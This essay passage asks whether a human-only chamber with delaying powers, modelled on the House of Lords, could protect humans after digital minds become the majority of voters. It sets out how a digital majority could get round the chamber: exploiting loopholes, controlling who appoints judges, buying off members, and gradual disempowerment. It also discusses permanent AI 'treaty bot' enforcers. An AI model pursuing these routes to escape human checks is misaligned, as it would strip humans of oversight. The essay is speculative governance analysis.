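The majority might therefore offer a delay of four days, which would give digital minds slightly more than a subjective year to reconsider, but human members only four days to read the bill and consult their voters. In 1948, Labour and the Conservatives disagreed about whether the Lords' delay was meant to let MPs think again or to let voters hear the arguments. No single period would suit both purposes when digital minds and humans think at such different speeds.

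The more a delay hurts the majority, the more leverage it gives the chamber, but the more reason the majority has to remove the chamber. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, for limits on AI in general, the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value it sacrifices. Labour waited out the Lords' two-year delay in order to shorten it, but digital minds might find even one year intolerable.

### Using the procedure to tighten itself

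As in 1949, the majority could shorten the delay by the procedure it used for other bills, unless the constitution let the chamber veto that change.

A digital majority that thought much faster than humans and discounted each subjective year by 10% would gain almost nothing from a reform that took effect a calendar year later, because the delay would reduce the reform's value as much as any other bill's. It would have little reason to wait as Attlee did and a strong reason to look for something quicker. The majority that most wanted to end the delay would therefore be the most tempted to bend or break the rules.

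A digital majority would probably be good at bending the rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that advanced AI will give its users better strategic skills than elite human teams have, including skill at finding loopholes and interpreting rules in their own favour. British politicians and lawyers found loopholes in the 1911 Act without such help. A digital majority could also spend subjective centuries studying a constitution drafted by humans.

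The chamber's power would depend heavily on who interpreted the rules. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could come to draft laws, interpret them and even decide cases. If the digital house chose the judges, those judges could narrow the chamber's veto without any amendment to the constitution. To guard against this, the chamber would need a share in appointing them.

### Relying on restraint

Elected human members would have less reason than the peers to hold back, and their voters might punish them for giving way. A digital majority could not expect them to follow the Salisbury convention merely because it had won an election in which humans were heavily outnumbered.

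Human members might still hold back because they were afraid of losing their powers, or because they had come to depend on the digital side for advice. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A chamber that asked digital advisers whether a bill would harm humans, and always accepted the answer, would hardly ever use its veto.

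The peers never needed MPs to explain bills to them, but human members who refused all help from AI could end up voting on laws they did not understand. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests. These would help the chamber only if its members could tell a faithful delegate from one that only seemed faithful.

### Offering exemptions to members

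Exemptions like those of 1999 and 2026 would probably be the easiest of the British methods to copy. A digital majority could offer members much more than seats and titles. Bostrom and Shulman expect advanced AI to make great wealth, perfect health and extreme longevity possible for humans. Giving all this to a few hundred members would cost a vast digital economy almost nothing.

The members' private interests could easily differ from those of other humans. Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), an online essay, compares humans in an AI economy with landowners in the Industrial Revolution. A reader argues in a comment on the essay that aristocrats were individuals, that many gained personally from changes that weakened their class, and that some became industrialists.

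Elections would normally discourage members from betraying their voters, but members who voted to abolish their chamber would never face another election to it. Requiring a referendum among humans would be a better safeguard, because the digital majority would have to win over half of the voters instead of a few hundred members. It might still win the referendum by promising every human a comfortable income for life.

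Humans would then have to rely on a promise they could no longer enforce. The life peers of 2026 took little risk, since a title and a seat for life are easy to grant and the government had no reason to take them back. But an income for all humans would have to continue for generations, under majorities that had never agreed to it.

### Digital minds made to support the chamber

Unlike the peers, humans might for a while be able to choose what future voters will want. To protect humans after they are outnumbered, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well, want to uphold the arrangement, and want the next generation of digital minds to support it too.

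If this worked, a human-only chamber would hardly need a veto. Every British government that curbed the Lords had a Commons majority willing to do so, and here that majority would not exist.

The supermajority supporting the chamber would have to last. Suppose 99% of digital minds supported the chamber but doubled their numbers every two months, while the other 1% doubled every month. The supporters would lose their majority after a little over 13 months. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated competition would let whatever reproduced fastest override the values of existing electorates. Supporters would therefore need limits on copying to keep their majority.

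The main moral objection is that creators would be shaping voters' minds to get their consent. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with shaping children. Few people object when parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but editing a child's genes to guarantee that respect would be more troubling, because it would bypass the child's own judgement.

They reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. They add that a digital mind could have a mild preference for respecting humans that caused no inner conflict and did not interfere with the rest of its life, whereas an engineered human might feel torn between the implanted desire and deeper ones.

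The second reply matters because the strongest objections concern much more demanding cases. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that creating AIs that want only to serve humans would impair their autonomy, even if they were happy and free to leave. He compares them with a wife utterly devoted to serving her husband. The AIs would be more servile because they would have no other desires.

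A digital mind that had its own friends and ambitions, and also wanted humans to keep their chamber, would not be a servant in this sense. Bales suspects that creators can choose a mind's desires without impairing its autonomy if they do so for the mind's own good and leave it plenty of freedom. But he also thinks that autonomy suffers when a mind has certain desires because they serve its creator, and humans would be instilling support for their chamber to protect themselves. His argument therefore counts to some degree against engineering that support. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends even designing robots that want to serve, so he would presumably accept this milder case.

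Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, want such minds to be free to explore values other than those their designers might impose. But digital voters who could freely reconsider their support for the chamber might abolish it, and that support could be made reliable only by restricting their freedom. A mild preference for the chamber that voters could revise seems defensible, but it would protect humans much less than Shulman and Bostrom's supermajority.

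Changing minds that already exist would be worse. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that wants Emma, a humanlike AI, to consent to how it treats her. If the company engineers her consent, she cannot have agreed beforehand to the engineering. Humans who wanted supporters would therefore have to create them before a hostile digital electorate appeared, since they could not decently convert it later.

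*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a bargain instead of engineered support. The state would make AIs legal persons and let them own the computers they need to exist and their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The paper argues that giving many separate AIs this legal security would keep any one of them from trying to dominate the others.

This would give digital minds a genuine reason to defend the law, which is better than installing the preference in them. But they could defend their own property rights and still abolish the human chamber. Those rights and the chamber would have to be part of the same bargain, so that nobody could remove one without endangering the other. Such a bargain also works best among parties who can hurt one another. *Artificial Persons* notes that the philosopher John Rawls based his theory of justice on people of roughly similar powers,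 none of whom could dominate the rest, and doubts that this would hold once some citizens were AIs.

### AI enforcers of the constitution

In 1911 the peers' last defence was the King, who gave way because ministers with a majority pressed him. Bostrom and Shulman imagine "treaty bots", AIs designed to enforce a treaty, constitution or law permanently, which could not give way as he did. A treaty bot enforcing a human-only chamber's veto might control the systems that put laws into effect and refuse to apply any bill the chamber had not passed. Exact copies with the same commitment could replace it indefinitely.

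Both sides would have to trust the enforcer. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways to achieve this:

- **Build it together.** Both parties construct a treaty bot that each can understand. This fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other is unable to detect.
- **Let the less capable side build it.** The more capable side then inspects the result. This removes the danger that the more capable side will hide something, but it fails if the less capable side cannot build a good enough enforcer.

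Humans facing much more intelligent digital minds would be the less capable side, so the second method would suit them better. Bostrom and Shulman think that many such enforcers would need at least human-level intelligence. Humans would therefore have to build a very advanced AI, and be sure of its loyalty, before the majority they feared became too powerful to accept it.

The enforcers might themselves be conscious. If so, Bales's objection would apply to them more strongly than to ordinary digital voters, because their creators would have made them for a single duty.

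A permanent enforcer could also protect an injustice. Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could preserve minority rights or a tyranny. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that such agreements could last even if both parties came to regret them. An enforcer built in 1900 to protect the British constitution would have kept the peers' veto and the ban on women voting in parliamentary elections.

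Bostrom and Shulman therefore advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially any that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them. For a human-only chamber, enforcing a procedure would be safer than enforcing a result. The enforcer could protect the chamber's veto until both houses agreed to change it. The houses could then correct a shared mistake, although humans could still use the rule to keep a privilege they no longer deserved.

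### Whether legal protection would outlast human power

A veto works only if officials, judges and soldiers respect it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served humans reasonably well partly because institutions need humans. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices, fight and mostly obey the law without being forced. Wages have made up around 60% of the US economy for over a century.

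If AI did most of this work, governments could have less reason to care what humans wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. They call the process gradual disempowerment, because humans could lose control through many small changes without any AI seizing power.

The cavalry officers who threatened to resign over Ulster in 1914 show how much a government's dependence on human soldiers can matter. If a digital majority with an automated army ignored the chamber's veto, there might be no human officers to refuse its orders.

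A digital majority might never need to break the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic procedures could continue while AI systems wrote and carried out most policy, leaving elected humans with less and less influence. The British monarch's power to refuse assent to bills had similarly become a formality by 1911. A human-only chamber could likewise keep its legal veto but become too weak to use it.

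Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such predictions for treating technology as the main force and people as bystanders. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it. People would notice they were losing power, organise against it and perhaps cause serious social conflict, so the process might stall or reverse.

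This is a fair criticism of any claim that the decline would be smooth. It is strongest for the early years, when human workers could still strike and soldiers could still refuse orders. A human-only chamber might give such opposition a leader and a legal means of acting. But Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it became effective. Once a state can do this, Jedlička's argument is less reason for hope.

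Wealth might not protect them for long either. In his essay, Millidge argues that owners of existing capital lose their share of a fast-growing economy unless they capture almost all the new value. Losing 1% of their share in each round of investment would leave them with half of it after 69 rounds, and losing 50% each time would leave about 3% after five. Humans could still become richer as their share shrank, because the whole economy would be growing.

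One reply to Millidge is that humans could keep most of the capital if they could build AIs completely loyal to them, as if some of the new industrialists and workers had devoted themselves to enriching the aristocrats. This could work, but it requires the same control over digital minds' motives that makes engineered support morally doubtful.

Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power. The reverse happened to the peers, who lost their veto decades before their wealth seriously declined. His prediction may still be right for humans, who would start out controlling every government, but it gives them no reason to expect their political power to be permanent.

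The chamber could even speed up humans' loss of economic power if it used its veto mainly to obtain larger state payments. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution makes people more dependent on the state. Owning land or shares would give humans more independence, though by Millidge's argument the relative value of these assets would still decline.

Competition between countries would put a pressure on a human-only chamber that the Lords hardly faced. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that limit AI to fall behind those that do not, unless states coordinate. A chamber that held up every important bill for a year could put its country at a serious disadvantage against rivals run entirely by faster minds. Even digital voters who liked humans might then support removing the chamber's powers for the sake of national security.

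Legal protection can still last if the majority wants to keep it, as New Zealand's Māori seats have. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI influence would mostly be temporary but could give people time to find something more durable. A human-only chamber could serve this purpose if it used its early years, while the economy and the army still needed humans, to negotiate with digital minds and secure wide human ownership of property.
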